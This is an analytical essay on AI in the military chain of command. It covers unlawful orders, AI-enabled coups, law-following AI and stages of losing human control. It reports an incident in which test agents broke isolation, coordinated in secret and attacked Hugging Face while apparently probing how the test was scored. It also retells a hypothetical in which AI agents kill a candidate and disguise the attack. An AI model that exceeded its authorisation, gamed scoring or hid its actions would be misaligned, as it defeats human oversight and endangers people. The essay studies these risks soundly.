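Their most visible job is to turn a broad aim into specific orders. Each of them decides something that the order from above left open. In the strait operation, the president might want to stop the attacks on shipping without starting a wider war. The combatant commander decides that this means destroying launchers and leaving the enemy's air bases alone. A subordinate commander starts with the northern half of the coast because a convoy will pass it on Thursday. The commander at sea sends drones over one stretch for an hour, and an operator decides that a particular truck is a launcher.

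People can follow an order even when it is vague. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, former Pentagon official Paul Scharre gives the example of a government that tells its troops they may defend themselves but must not start a war. The troops may not know exactly what that means in practice, but they can work it out from the situation. Scharre is not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

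Today's language models can discuss such an instruction sensibly, but it may be harder to tell whether they would apply it as the president intended. If every ship used the same software, a misreading could misdirect all of them at once, rather than the one ship that a captain's misreading would affect.

The intermediate ranks also report problems upward. The commander at sea might find that the launchers park beside the fish market every morning, so nobody can meet both the president's deadline and the limit on civilian casualties. Someone higher up then has to change the deadline or the limit. Human ranks are far from perfect at this, because officers have reasons to hold back bad news. If six officers stand between a unit and the president, and each passes on a warning 90% of the time, it gets through only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Software could send every warning straight to the president,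 who would then have to find time to read them all.

### Refusing an unlawful order

The third job of these ranks is to refuse unlawful orders. This is risky under American military law, because disobeying a lawful order is a crime and courts generally presume that orders are lawful. The presumption doesn't cover a plainly criminal order. Soldiers who carry out such an order can't use it as a defence if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it was unlawful.

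The duty to disobey unlawful orders applies even to orders from the commander in chief. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers a president who orders the military to assassinate a political rival. The president might be immune from prosecution, but the order would still be unlawful and a soldier would have to disobey it.

Officers' refusals helped defeat a coup in Moscow in August 1991. Hardline Soviet officials held President Mikhail Gorbachev captive, announced he was ill and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the Russian parliament building. On the evening of 19 August, a deputy defence minister ordered General Pavel Grachev to arrest Yeltsin and his inner circle. Grachev told The Moscow Times (2011) that he and all his deputies refused, although they knew they would face a military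 tribunal if the coup succeeded.

The plotters also wanted the KGB's elite Alpha Group to storm the building. In the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men Who Had the Guts to Say No*, Yeltsin describes how superiors threatened about 20 of the group's commanders with court-martial and execution, first one by one and then together in a gym. All refused. The plotters had given up by 21 August.

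Yeltsin and Grachev had obvious reasons to tell a heroic story, and Grachev later became Yeltsin's defence minister. *The August Coup*, on the university website Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, also describes soldiers and KGB units refusing to fire on demonstrators. But few troops changed sides, and the crowds around the parliament may well have mattered more, because the Soviet defence minister feared a massacre and never ordered the advance. The two explanations fit together quite well, because a crowd is more of an obstacle to a general who doubts that his soldiers will fire on it, and he would have no such doubt about obedient machines.

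South Korea's commander in chief, President Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers still managed to meet and vote against martial law within three hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

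Half-hearted obedience would be hard to build into a machine. A soldier who doubts an order can walk slowly, ask for clarification or fail to find the right location, all without openly refusing. If a drone behaved this way, engineers would consider it defective and repair it.

### One person's attention

Scharre thinks armies have layers of squads, platoons, companies and battalions mainly because of the limits of human cognition. Nobody could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. He compares this to team sports, which mostly have five to a dozen or so players on a side. A football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls would need a completely different organisation.

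Delegation overcomes this limit very efficiently. If every commander has five subordinates, seven levels of them reach

5⁷ = 78,125 units

The 19,530 commanders between the person at the top and those units each have up to 12 minutes an hour for every subordinate. If the person at the top did all of those commanders' work, each unit would get about a twentieth of a second per hour.

A smaller force would still be far too large. If one person gave 30 seconds an hour to each of 10,000 weapons, this would take

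10,000 × 30 = 300,000 seconds

or about 83 hours of attention every hour.

Software could remove the need for layers of command by letting weapons coordinate with each other. Scharre expects that swarms of drones may eventually attack from several directions at once, repair their own communications network and respond to the enemy faster than people could, which he thinks could take several decades. People might then be able to change the swarm's general guidance but not intervene in each move.

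That would solve the coordination problem, but the president would have no more time than before. The software could send the president only the hard cases. A president who did nothing else for 12 hours a day and spent five minutes on each case could decide 144 a day. If each of the 10,000 weapons produced one hard case a day, the president would see about 1.4% of them, and the software would choose which ones. It might leave out the fish market because it had wrongly classified the stalls as military stores.

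Presidents today see an even smaller share of the decisions in a war. But by the time an order reaches the coast, thousands of people have had some chance to notice that it makes no sense there, while with automated ranks no one but the president would be looking.

In practice, the president would decide the aim of the war, the limits on how the machines fight it, which software to trust, and when to start and stop. These decisions are important and could have larger effects than before. Suppose the president raises the casualty threshold from five to ten so that the machines can destroy one valuable launcher. The software might apply the new number along the whole coast within seconds, whereas a human commander might ask whether the president meant it to apply everywhere.

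The president could still call off the whole operation, but would have to decide whether to do so using reports from the same software that was running it. In effect, the president would be making one deployment decision for an entire campaign. This is close to the war fought on preset instructions that Dutch ministers said in 2016 they could not imagine.

A government could hire inspectors to provide independent information. If each case took half an hour, 100 inspectors could check 1,600 engagements in an eight-hour day. This would restore part of the reporting that the old ranks did, but not their ability to refuse orders. For that, the inspectors would need the power to stop an attack, which would put humans back in the chain of command.

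### A leader who needs nobody's cooperation

A president who no longer needs officers to fight a foreign war might not need them to stay in power at home either. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed other people to fight for them and run the state. If machines replaced those people and were loyal to one person, this limit would disappear. The machines might also be secretly loyal to someone who helped build them, so the person who seized power might not be the president.

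O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story set in 2032. A president is losing an election campaign and would rather face her opponent's running mate. The military lets AI advisers pass on presidential orders directly, in case the secretary of defense cannot be reached in a crisis. She uses one of these advisers to secretly order a team of AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents look up his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. They also imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

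In today's military, the same plot would require people who could refuse, warn the target or talk to a journalist, and who would have to worry about prison. O'Keefe and colleagues stress the threat of prosecution because it is a powerful restraint on officials but does not work on software. That difference matters more if the president is safe from prosecution. In 2024, the Supreme Court gave presidents immunity for some official acts, and lawyers disagree about whether the ruling would cover an order like this one.

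Needing many people also provides some protection. If a plot needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will refuse. The plotters may be able to replace that person, but they would then have a witness. Twenty copies of the same program would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of a refusal would stay near 10%. The 88% figure is only a rough illustration, because real officers aren't fully independent. The Alpha commanders, for example, may have given each other courage in the gym.

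A would-be dictator who relied on automated forces would also be taking a risk. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and can't easily use humans to control it. A selfish president might therefore want to keep some human soldiers. This is not very reassuring, because a president who expects to go to prison after losing an election may accept the risk. An honest president would face the same problem if the software stopped obeying, because there would be no other armed force to send against it.

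### Machines that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should require AI agents to follow the law, at least in sensitive government work. A law-following agent would be loyal to the person it works for but would refuse to do anything illegal for them. An "AI henchman", by contrast, would obey the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble. The government would have to check which kind of agent it had before using it. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) call it essential to verify that agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. One possible way to enforce this would be to design chips that run only certified agents, and for Congress to require the government to use only those chips.

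Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code, which is very difficult for a rule such as proportionality. Language models can read the laws themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider keeping AI agents out of government altogether, but are sceptical because the government would lose efficiency, might be unable to supervise advanced AI without AI of its own, and could fall behind foreign rivals.

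Soldiers do not always refuse criminal orders, and a fair comparison with these machines has to account for that. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley, whom a court-martial convicted of murder, said he had followed his captain's orders. Some soldiers there refused to shoot, and a helicopter crew landed to protect some of the villagers, but most of the victims had no such help. Seven months before the Alpha Group's commanders refused to attack the Russian parliament, its men helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, where Soviet forces killed more than a dozen civilians.

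A well-designed machine might do better than this, since it would not fear execution or want revenge for a dead friend. It could also require a record of who gave each order. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) quotes an officer who had been receiving orders to deploy troops against civilians since 1988, but only by telephone. The coup leaders of 1991 also refused to put their orders in writing, which made the generals suspect that the army would be blamed for any deaths. Software could reject every order without a named author, provided that no one could delete the record.

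Someone has to decide which orders the machine treats as unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several answers. The machine could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a strange conclusion and act on it. It could predict what a court would decide, ignoring the possibility of bribing the judge or getting a presidential pardon, but many legal rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If the machine had to accept these, a president could get it to treat an order as lawful by having a lawyer write a memo.

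The proposal for law-following AI leaves open whether a law that let machines reject the president's interpretation would be constitutional. More than forty scholars discussed the wider proposal at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines both the proposal's legal basis and its technical constraints. The technical side is also uncertain because, as with automatic nuclear launch systems, tests could cover only the situations the testers had thought of.

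Russia in 1993 shows how difficult the legal question could become. In September, Yeltsin dissolved the parliament. The Constitutional Court found that he had violated the constitution, and the parliament declared his vice president the acting president, so two men claimed to be commander in chief. In October, armed supporters of the parliament attacked the television centre. Grachev, who had refused to arrest Yeltsin two years earlier, then had tanks shell the parliament building on Yeltsin's behalf. A machine would have fired or refused depending on whether it was designed to follow the president's view of the law or the court's. Whoever chose the design beforehand would have had a large influence on who governed Russia.

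Someone also needs the power to correct mistaken refusals. If the software wrongly refused 1% of 10,000 lawful orders a day, it would block 100 a day. If the president could override refusals, the safeguard would not stop unlawful orders from the president. If nobody could, some units might fail to fight back when attacked. Judges could review refusals, but they would be slow, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge might change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. They suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

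Congress could set different rules for different uses of force. A human officer might be able to override an automated system's refusal to shoot at a missile, while any attack inside the United States would need approval from someone who does not answer to the president, since a few hours' delay usually does less harm there than in missile defense. Congress would also have to change the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops at home in some emergencies and largely decide when to do so.

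Software that follows the right legal rules could still carry out an unlawful attack if it had the wrong facts. Attacking a bus full of enemy fighters may be lawful, but attacking one carrying a senator is murder, and a president could tell the software that the senator's bus was full of terrorists. People plotting the attack could also divide the work, so that one AI agent looked up the route, another tested the bus's software for weaknesses, and neither had any reason to refuse. Human subordinates can fall for the same tricks, but they also watch the news, talk to each other and might recognise the senator's bus. One way to keep this protection would be to send every order to use force at home through several human officers, each with separate sources of information and the power to stop it.

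## Whether the whole chain could be automated

A chain of command in which several officers can stop an order still depends on people. Whole-chain automation would remove all of them. It means replacing every human decision in the chain with a machine's, including the commander in chief's. People who call this impossible or unrealistic may be making any of four claims:

- **Conceptual:** someone must always have switched the system on, so a human decision remains.
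- **Legal:** military offices and duties belong to persons, so a machine can't hold them.
- **Technical:** no machine could do the work.
- **Political:** no state would want one to.

Evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to the others. For example, a machine that was brilliant at strategy would still be ineligible for the presidency without a constitutional amendment.

### Someone must have switched it on

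Somebody has to build a military system, connect it to weapons and activate it. Even the Soviet Perimeter system needed a leader to turn it on in a crisis. The conceptual claim is therefore true, but it is true of every system people build, so it doesn't distinguish a closely controlled system from one that nobody controls.

Suppose that in 2030 a president activates a system that decides when the country should fight. She leaves office in 2033, and voters elect a successor who promised to stay out of foreign wars. In 2038 the system attacks another country over a dispute that began the year before. A human decision led to this war, but a former president made that decision seven years before the dispute began.

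The longer ago an automated chain was activated, the less likely its instructions are to match what anyone wants. If each year there is a 10% chance that a change, such as a new government or alliance, makes the instructions wrong, they have a 59% chance of still being right after five years (0.9⁵) and a 35% chance after ten (0.9¹⁰).

Laws and treaties also bind people who had no part in making them. NATO's founding treaty of 1949 commits its members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. But each member decides what action it "deems necessary", so the government in office at the time interprets the promise, whereas the system in the example would interpret its own instructions.

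If the successor could switch the system off, knew what it was about to do and had time to stop it, leaving it on would be a present decision. If the system went from its first warning to its first strike in ten minutes at night, the switch would only give control over what happened after that strike. It is more useful to ask whether anyone can stop the system today, and would know when to, than whether anyone ever started it.

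### Offices that belong to persons

The American Constitution requires the president to be a natural-born citizen who is at least 35 years old, which rules out software. Statutes reserve the combatant commands for officers and limit the president's power to delegate, and the law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* argues that officers should command AI agents much as they command troops, but it acknowledges that an AI agent, unlike a person ordered into a position, doesn't become answerable for what it does there. The commander therefore has to hold all the authority and bear all the risk.

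This claim is strong as a description of current law but weaker as a forecast, because governments can change laws. A dictator might need only a decree to do so. In the United States, Congress could let software hold a combatant command by passing an ordinary statute. Letting software hold the presidency would take a constitutional amendment, which normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

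Governments can also ignore the law. In a 2015 review of weapons bans, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and its partner committee on international law found that compliance was generally good, with no documented use of biological weapons since they were banned. Iraq and Syria had used chemical weapons, but this was followed by international condemnation and, eventually, the supervised dismantling of their stockpiles. Legal bans can therefore make a practice rare and give other states grounds to act against it, but they don't make it impossible.

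A government could also follow the letter of the law while giving up most of what the law protects. The Constitution requires the president to be a person, but it doesn't require that person to read a recommendation before approving it.

### What the machines of 2026 can do

The best-known scholarly arguments that command resists automation date from 2014 to 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. METR, an American research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of about four minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least 240 times as long, and warned that its current tests can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours.

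Average task length is a poor guide to whether a system can do a particular job, because results are uneven. War on the Rocks reports that, in METR's raw data, Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

AI agents have also gone beyond what people authorised them to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of the attack, and METR published an independent investigation the same month. METR found that about 1,200 agents that the designers had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed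 to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The agents could pursue a goal for a long time and coordinate in large numbers, as an automated command staff would need to do. But they also attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

### A machine that writes its own target list

*The Strategic Robot Problem* (Roff, 2014) examines how armed forces create military objectives and derive potential targets from them. This comes before the question often debated about autonomous weapons, which is whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian. Roff argues that drawing up a target list is "inherently strategic". A machine that can do it takes over part of the commander's role, which undermines the existing command structure and makes the humans in it redundant.

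The imagined strait operation shows why drawing up a target list involves strategy. To stop the attacks on shipping, a planner could list the launcher trucks, the depots that supply them, the port where the missiles arrive, or the ministry that gives the orders. Destroying the trucks would treat the attacks as a local problem. Bombing the ministry might end them sooner, but it could also start the wider war that the president hoped to avoid. The choice of list therefore largely determines what kind of war is fought. CSIS has published a related warning that the strategic effects of tactical decisions made with AI support will be hard to contain.

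Roff's argument suggests that automation is possible, though people who think otherwise often find the argument useful. She gives moral and prudential reasons for caution, which would be unnecessary if no machine could ever draw up such a list.

The Pentagon has since begun to automate some of this work. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously. According to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026), the agents turn what they find into structured options for commanders within seconds, while humans keep authority over targeting decisions. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

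Authority over the final choice may leave a commander with little of the decision. Suppose that a staff has 200 possible targets and wants to pick the first five. There are about 2.5 billion ways to do this:

(200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 2,535,650,040

If software presents three of these sets, the commander chooses among them, and the software has already excluded all the others. Human staffs also present only a few options, but a commander can ask a human planner why the port is missing and can usually hold the planner responsible for the answer.

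A machine with narrow instructions, such as to list every launcher truck near the coast, decides little about the war, so redundancy doesn't follow automatically. Roff's argument fits much better if the commander asks it for whatever will reopen the strait fastest.

The Hugging Face attack looks like a small version of her problem. People had set the goal, and the agents found an intermediate objective, learning how the scoring worked, which led them to a target outside the test. A system has to set intermediate objectives to complete long tasks, so engineers couldn't simply remove this ability. They would have to limit which objectives the system may pursue, and in this case the limits failed.

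Current language models may also be poor at staff work. Military Strategy Magazine describes experiments by the US Army War College with staff officers from the Army's headquarters for North America. The models lacked reliable calculation, real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory. A planner with those weaknesses might assign a drone to a launcher it can't reach. But the criticism applies to staff systems built only on language models, and engineers can connect a model to mapping software, a calculator and a database, so it is a better argument against using such a system today than against ever building one.

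### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether an object is a launcher or what the enemy will do next. Judgment means deciding what is worth having and what to give up for it. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable because prediction isn't useful without them. They expect AI to make people more important in war because good data and clear judgment are often missing there.

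*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) makes an earlier version of the argument. It compares this to bread and butter, in that people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. It also sorts military tasks by how much data is available and how easy it is to define the judgment in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment is easy to define** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon attacks the wrong target |
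| **Judgment is difficult** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

A simple calculation shows what prediction leaves out. Suppose that after a week of strikes the president can continue or offer a ceasefire. Software predicts that continuing has a 70% chance of making the strait safe and a 20% chance of causing a wider war. For a ceasefire offer, the figures are 40% and 5%. Let a safe strait be worth 1 and let a wider war cost *c*. Continuing is better if

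0.7 − 0.2*c* > 0.4 − 0.05*c*, or *c* < 2

The strikes should continue if the president thinks the harm of a wider war would be less than twice the benefit of a safe strait, and stop otherwise. Even perfect forecasts would not supply *c*, the president's judgment of how large that harm is relative to the benefit.

When people can define the relevant values in advance, one human judgment can cover many cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that this encourages organisations to concentrate decisions at the top, with machines carrying out the commander's orders. When the cases differ too much, people lower down have to make new judgments for each prediction, and power spreads out. A corporal with access to AI might then need to understand both the local politics and the faults in the software.

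This is a problem for automating the whole chain. A combatant commander's software could take its values from the president, but a machine acting as president would have nobody above it to supply them. Either a person must have set its values beforehand, as in the example of the 2030 activation, or the machine must work them out itself.

Machines are better at the last of these than they were in 2022. A current language model can suggest a value for *c*, give reasons for it and change it when someone objects. Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about machine learning as prediction, and explicitly set aside progress towards automating the whole human mind. If their claim is that a machine can't produce anything resembling a judgment, later systems have weakened it. Georgia Tech's summary of the article describes judgment as the place where humans must intervene, but the economics shows only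 that somebody or something has to supply it.

A model's ability to produce a judgment also doesn't make that judgment trustworthy. In simulated nuclear crises, the same model made very different choices with a deadline than without one. A president's values can also shift under pressure, but voters chose that president and can choose another.

The Hugging Face case supports the two authors' more practical point that objectives are hard to specify. The designers wanted to measure hacking skill, but hundreds of agents investigated the scoring. In a war, software told to reduce the number of missile launches might provoke the enemy into using up its missiles early. A staff officer would probably know that the president hadn't meant this.

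An enemy would look for such gaps. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that once AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem. If the software learns to find launcher trucks, the enemy may move its missiles to fishing boats, corrupt the training data or try to split the opposing alliance. METR's tasks stay the same while a system works on them, so success on them is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy trying to make what it has learned useless.

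The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that organisations will do what they need to do. Armies may use less human judgment even as it becomes more valuable, because accepting the machine's answer is faster and requires fewer trained people.

### Whether anyone can model a commander's reasoning

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the strongest claim that the whole chain cannot be automated, in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that machine learning relies on induction, while war demands decisions based on abduction, and that more data or computing power cannot turn induction into abduction. They apply this argument to both tactical and strategic command.

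Induction infers a general pattern from many cases. Abduction starts from a surprising fact and looks for the best explanation. Suppose the enemy's launchers have fired every morning for three weeks, and one morning they don't. A purely inductive system would predict that firing will resume the next day, while a commander would ask why it stopped. The enemy may have run out of missiles, may be saving them for Thursday's convoy, or may want to talk. Each possibility requires a different response, and the past three weeks of data contain no example of any of them.

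The distinction is useful, but it concerns how a system learns, which doesn't settle what it can do afterwards. A language model learns from patterns in text, yet if someone describes the silent launchers to it, it can list these explanations and suggest how to check them. People may disagree about whether this counts as abduction, but it matters more to a commander whether the explanations are good.

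Longer tasks challenge the argument more. An agent that works on a large program for hours will meet unexpected errors, and it has to think of a possible cause, test it, and try another if the test fails. Systems have become much better at this since 2023, partly through more computing power, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier between the two kinds of logic. Hunter and Bowen limited their argument to "narrow" AI, and a note in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* dismisses "general" AI as something that exists only in science fiction, but today's systems don't fit neatly into either category.

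The biggest hurdle, according to the same notes, is undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no step-by-step procedure can give the right answer in every case. Hunter and Bowen cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is complex enough to contain any computation, so no program can always work out who will win. War has far fewer fixed rules than a card game, but nobody has shown that people can solve undecidable problems either. A general only has to do better than the enemy in one war and doesn't need a method that works in every possible war.

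Human staffs also depend on induction. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* points out that officers use induction when they study an enemy's recent operations and deduction when they reason from its doctrine, and that inductive conclusions are never entirely certain. If using induction were enough to disqualify a machine, the same objection would apply to much of military intelligence.

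A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. The Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* quotes Hunter and Bowen, who write that command decisions need several kinds of inference and "the good judgement to know when to use each one". A model that completes a 30-hour task but fails a ten-second one seems to lack something like this judgement. It may apply a method just as confidently when the method doesn't work, and a commander who can't predict these failures has to check all of its output.

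Feedback is also much scarcer in war than in programming. An agent repairing a program can run it a hundred times in an afternoon and see at once whether the fault is gone. A president who misreads the silent launchers may not find out for weeks, and can't go back and try another explanation. Good results on programming tasks can't replace exercises against human opponents who may lie, change their aims and attack the software. A series of these exercises, with human staffs facing the same opponents for comparison, would be the best test short of war.

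The three arguments give good reasons to expect that a machine in command would do badly, especially against a clever enemy, but none of them shows that automating the chain is technically impossible. A government could put even a bad machine in command just by sending its output directly to the forces and no longer checking it. Whether that happens depends more on what the government wants than on what the machine can do.

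### Whether any state would want it

The Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs and its partner committee gave the classic statement of the political claim in 2015. They doubted that a state would want a weapon that carried out the whole targeting process, from setting the military objective to choosing the time and place of the attack, even if the technology became possible. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would develop one within the next few decades.

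Governments have some reason to keep people in the military chain of command. One report gives the example of the early Mars rovers, which NASA could have made fully autonomous. NASA kept the ability to correct them because one uncorrected fault could have ended an expensive mission. A government has even more to lose from an uncorrected fault in a war. Leaders also tend to like power, and a president would give it up by automating the presidency.

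The councils didn't rely on this completely. They warned that the growing complexity of autonomous systems might cause humans to lose some or nearly all control, and said states should take this possibility seriously.

The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the committee had changed their tone by 2021. In their update, they reported that countries including the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey and South Korea were working on autonomous weapons, and that rivalry between states had made international agreement less likely. They urged the Dutch government to seek an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, preferably in a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This recommendation suggests they thought some states might want such weapons.

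The two reports use "fully autonomous" differently, however. In 2015 the term meant a weapon that sets its own objectives, but in 2021 it covered any weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control, which is a much easier standard to meet. The new boundary between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is also unclear. The update calls the Harpy semi-autonomous, but the highest level of autonomy in the update includes weapons that select and attack targets on the basis of goals set at activation, "without further human involvement", which describes the Harpy well. The call for a ban is therefore good evidence that the councils had become more worried about autonomous weapons, but only weak evidence that they had come to expect states to automate command.

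The usual reply to the political claim is that states may have no choice but to automate. If a rival's automated staff can plan an attack in minutes, a country whose officers need a day may lose before they finish their plan. Both might prefer to keep people in charge, but neither wants to be slower. The councils accepted part of this reasoning. Their update recommends investing in semi-autonomous weapons as well as regulating them, partly because people react too slowly to stop a hypersonic missile.

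Some writers extend the argument to command. An article in War on the Rocks calls AI-enabled decision-making an inevitable feature of future warfare and says that advanced systems should shape command decisions. It also cautions that commanders could end up carrying out brilliant strategies that they can't understand. In 2021, an American government commission on AI warned that the technology would shrink the time for decisions "from minutes to seconds".

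In *Imaginaries of omniscience*, Suchman (2022) objects that the commission took an arms race with China for granted, which removed the option of not developing the technology, and that it treated every known weakness of AI as a reason to invest more. Her criticism is fair, since a race depends partly on each side's belief that the other won't stop. But a government that doubts there is a race still has to consider what happens if its rival believes there is one.

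The value of speed also varies along the chain. Suppose an operation takes 72 hours from the first proposal to the first strike: 60 for ships to get into position, 10 for the staff to plan, and 2 for the president to decide. Automating the staff's work could save up to 14% of the time, while automating the president's decision would save less than 3%. Competition therefore creates much more pressure to automate the middle of the chain than the top, except in missile defence, cyber operations and nuclear warning, where forces don't have to travel into position first.

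That calculation covers a single decision. If automated forces on both sides changed their plans every hour, the president would face 24 decisions a day, and would have to delegate most of them or give standing instructions. Pressure for speed at lower levels could therefore indirectly affect the president too.

Public American plans call for a great deal of military automation but stop well short of replacing the commander in chief. In a January 2026 memo on AI, Hegseth wrote that the military should become an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back" (quoted in Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*). GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, had 1.5 million users within six months, according to War on the Rocks. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous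 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had received deadlines for the work.

### Losing control in four stages

A government could come close to automating the whole chain without ever deciding to. Each office would approve one sensible change, a person would have switched on every component, and the president would still hold the office that the Constitution requires. The table divides this process into four stages and gives a sign of each that an outsider, such as a congressional committee with access to the records, could recognise.

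| Stage | What the person still does | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Weighs its advice against other views | The staff records its own assessment before seeing the machine's |
| The advice becomes the default | Accepts it unless something looks wrong | Officers have to justify rejecting the advice, but not accepting it |
| The person has a short veto | Can stop an action for a limited time | The action goes ahead if nobody answers, and a proper check takes longer than the time allowed |
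| The person learns afterwards | Reads about what happened | In the logs, the action comes before the first notice to any person |

Agent Network, as the Pentagon describes it, belongs to the first stage, as do the agents that Army Cyber Command began building in April 2026 for roles such as analysing networks. The command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human was still in the loop for all their work. But the command decides task by task what an agent may do alone, and lets it do more as it proves reliable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Anyone who wants to follow the change could ask each year for the list of tasks that agents may do alone.

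The move to the second stage is the hardest to see because no rule has to change. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI pushes sensing, targeting and parts of judgment deeper into the system without openly replacing the person who decides. The Modern War Institute calls the tendency to let the machine lead "minotaur drift" and wants armed forces to avoid it altogether at the strategic level. It is uncertain how strong this tendency is among officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with members of the public, notes that there has been little behavioural research on the tendency in military settings. The paper also considers the opposite error, in which people distrust a machine too soon.

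A low rejection rate doesn't show whether officers are catching the software's errors. Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and officers reject 20. If they rejected the 20 that were wrong, their control is excellent. If they rejected 20 at random, they would catch 0.4 errors on average. The rejection rate is 2% in both cases. Headquarters could test the officers by planting known errors during exercises and counting how many they catch.

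At the third stage, workload is a better guide to human control than official statements are. If software proposes 200 strikes an hour and three officers review them, each strike gets 54 seconds of one officer's time. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, the headquarters needs 34 reviewers. With only three, the officers can veto strikes but don't have time to judge them well. Oliverio reported a warning about this stage from a congressional hearing, that targeting may outpace human checks. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, similarly notes that time pressure can make oversight more formal than meaningful. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine describes future AI that initiates actions while humans monitor, which would make the third stage official.

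Some machines, such as a ship's gun in automatic mode, already work at the fourth stage for good reasons. The Army's Project Griffin aims to develop agents that detect malicious activity on its networks and respond on their own. The same stage can be harmless if people learn afterwards that software disconnected an infected computer, and disastrous if they learn that it bombed a port. A single answer to whether "the military" has lost control would therefore be misleading.

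A headquarters can keep a task at the first stage for decades, or move it back to an earlier stage after an accident. Moving back becomes harder with time, because people lose skills they don't use. According to another article in War on the Rocks, human supervision doesn't help if the supervisor lacks the experience to know what the correct result would be. If an army hasn't planned a campaign without software for ten years, its officers may have full authority to overrule the software but not know what to do instead. The army would also have lost the subordinates who might once have refused an order.

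Regular practice could slow this down. A staff could plan one exercise in four without the software, then compare its plan with the software's. This would take time, and the human plan might well be worse. But the commander would learn whether anyone could take over if the software failed, and would notice a steady decline in the results long before a strike made it apparent.
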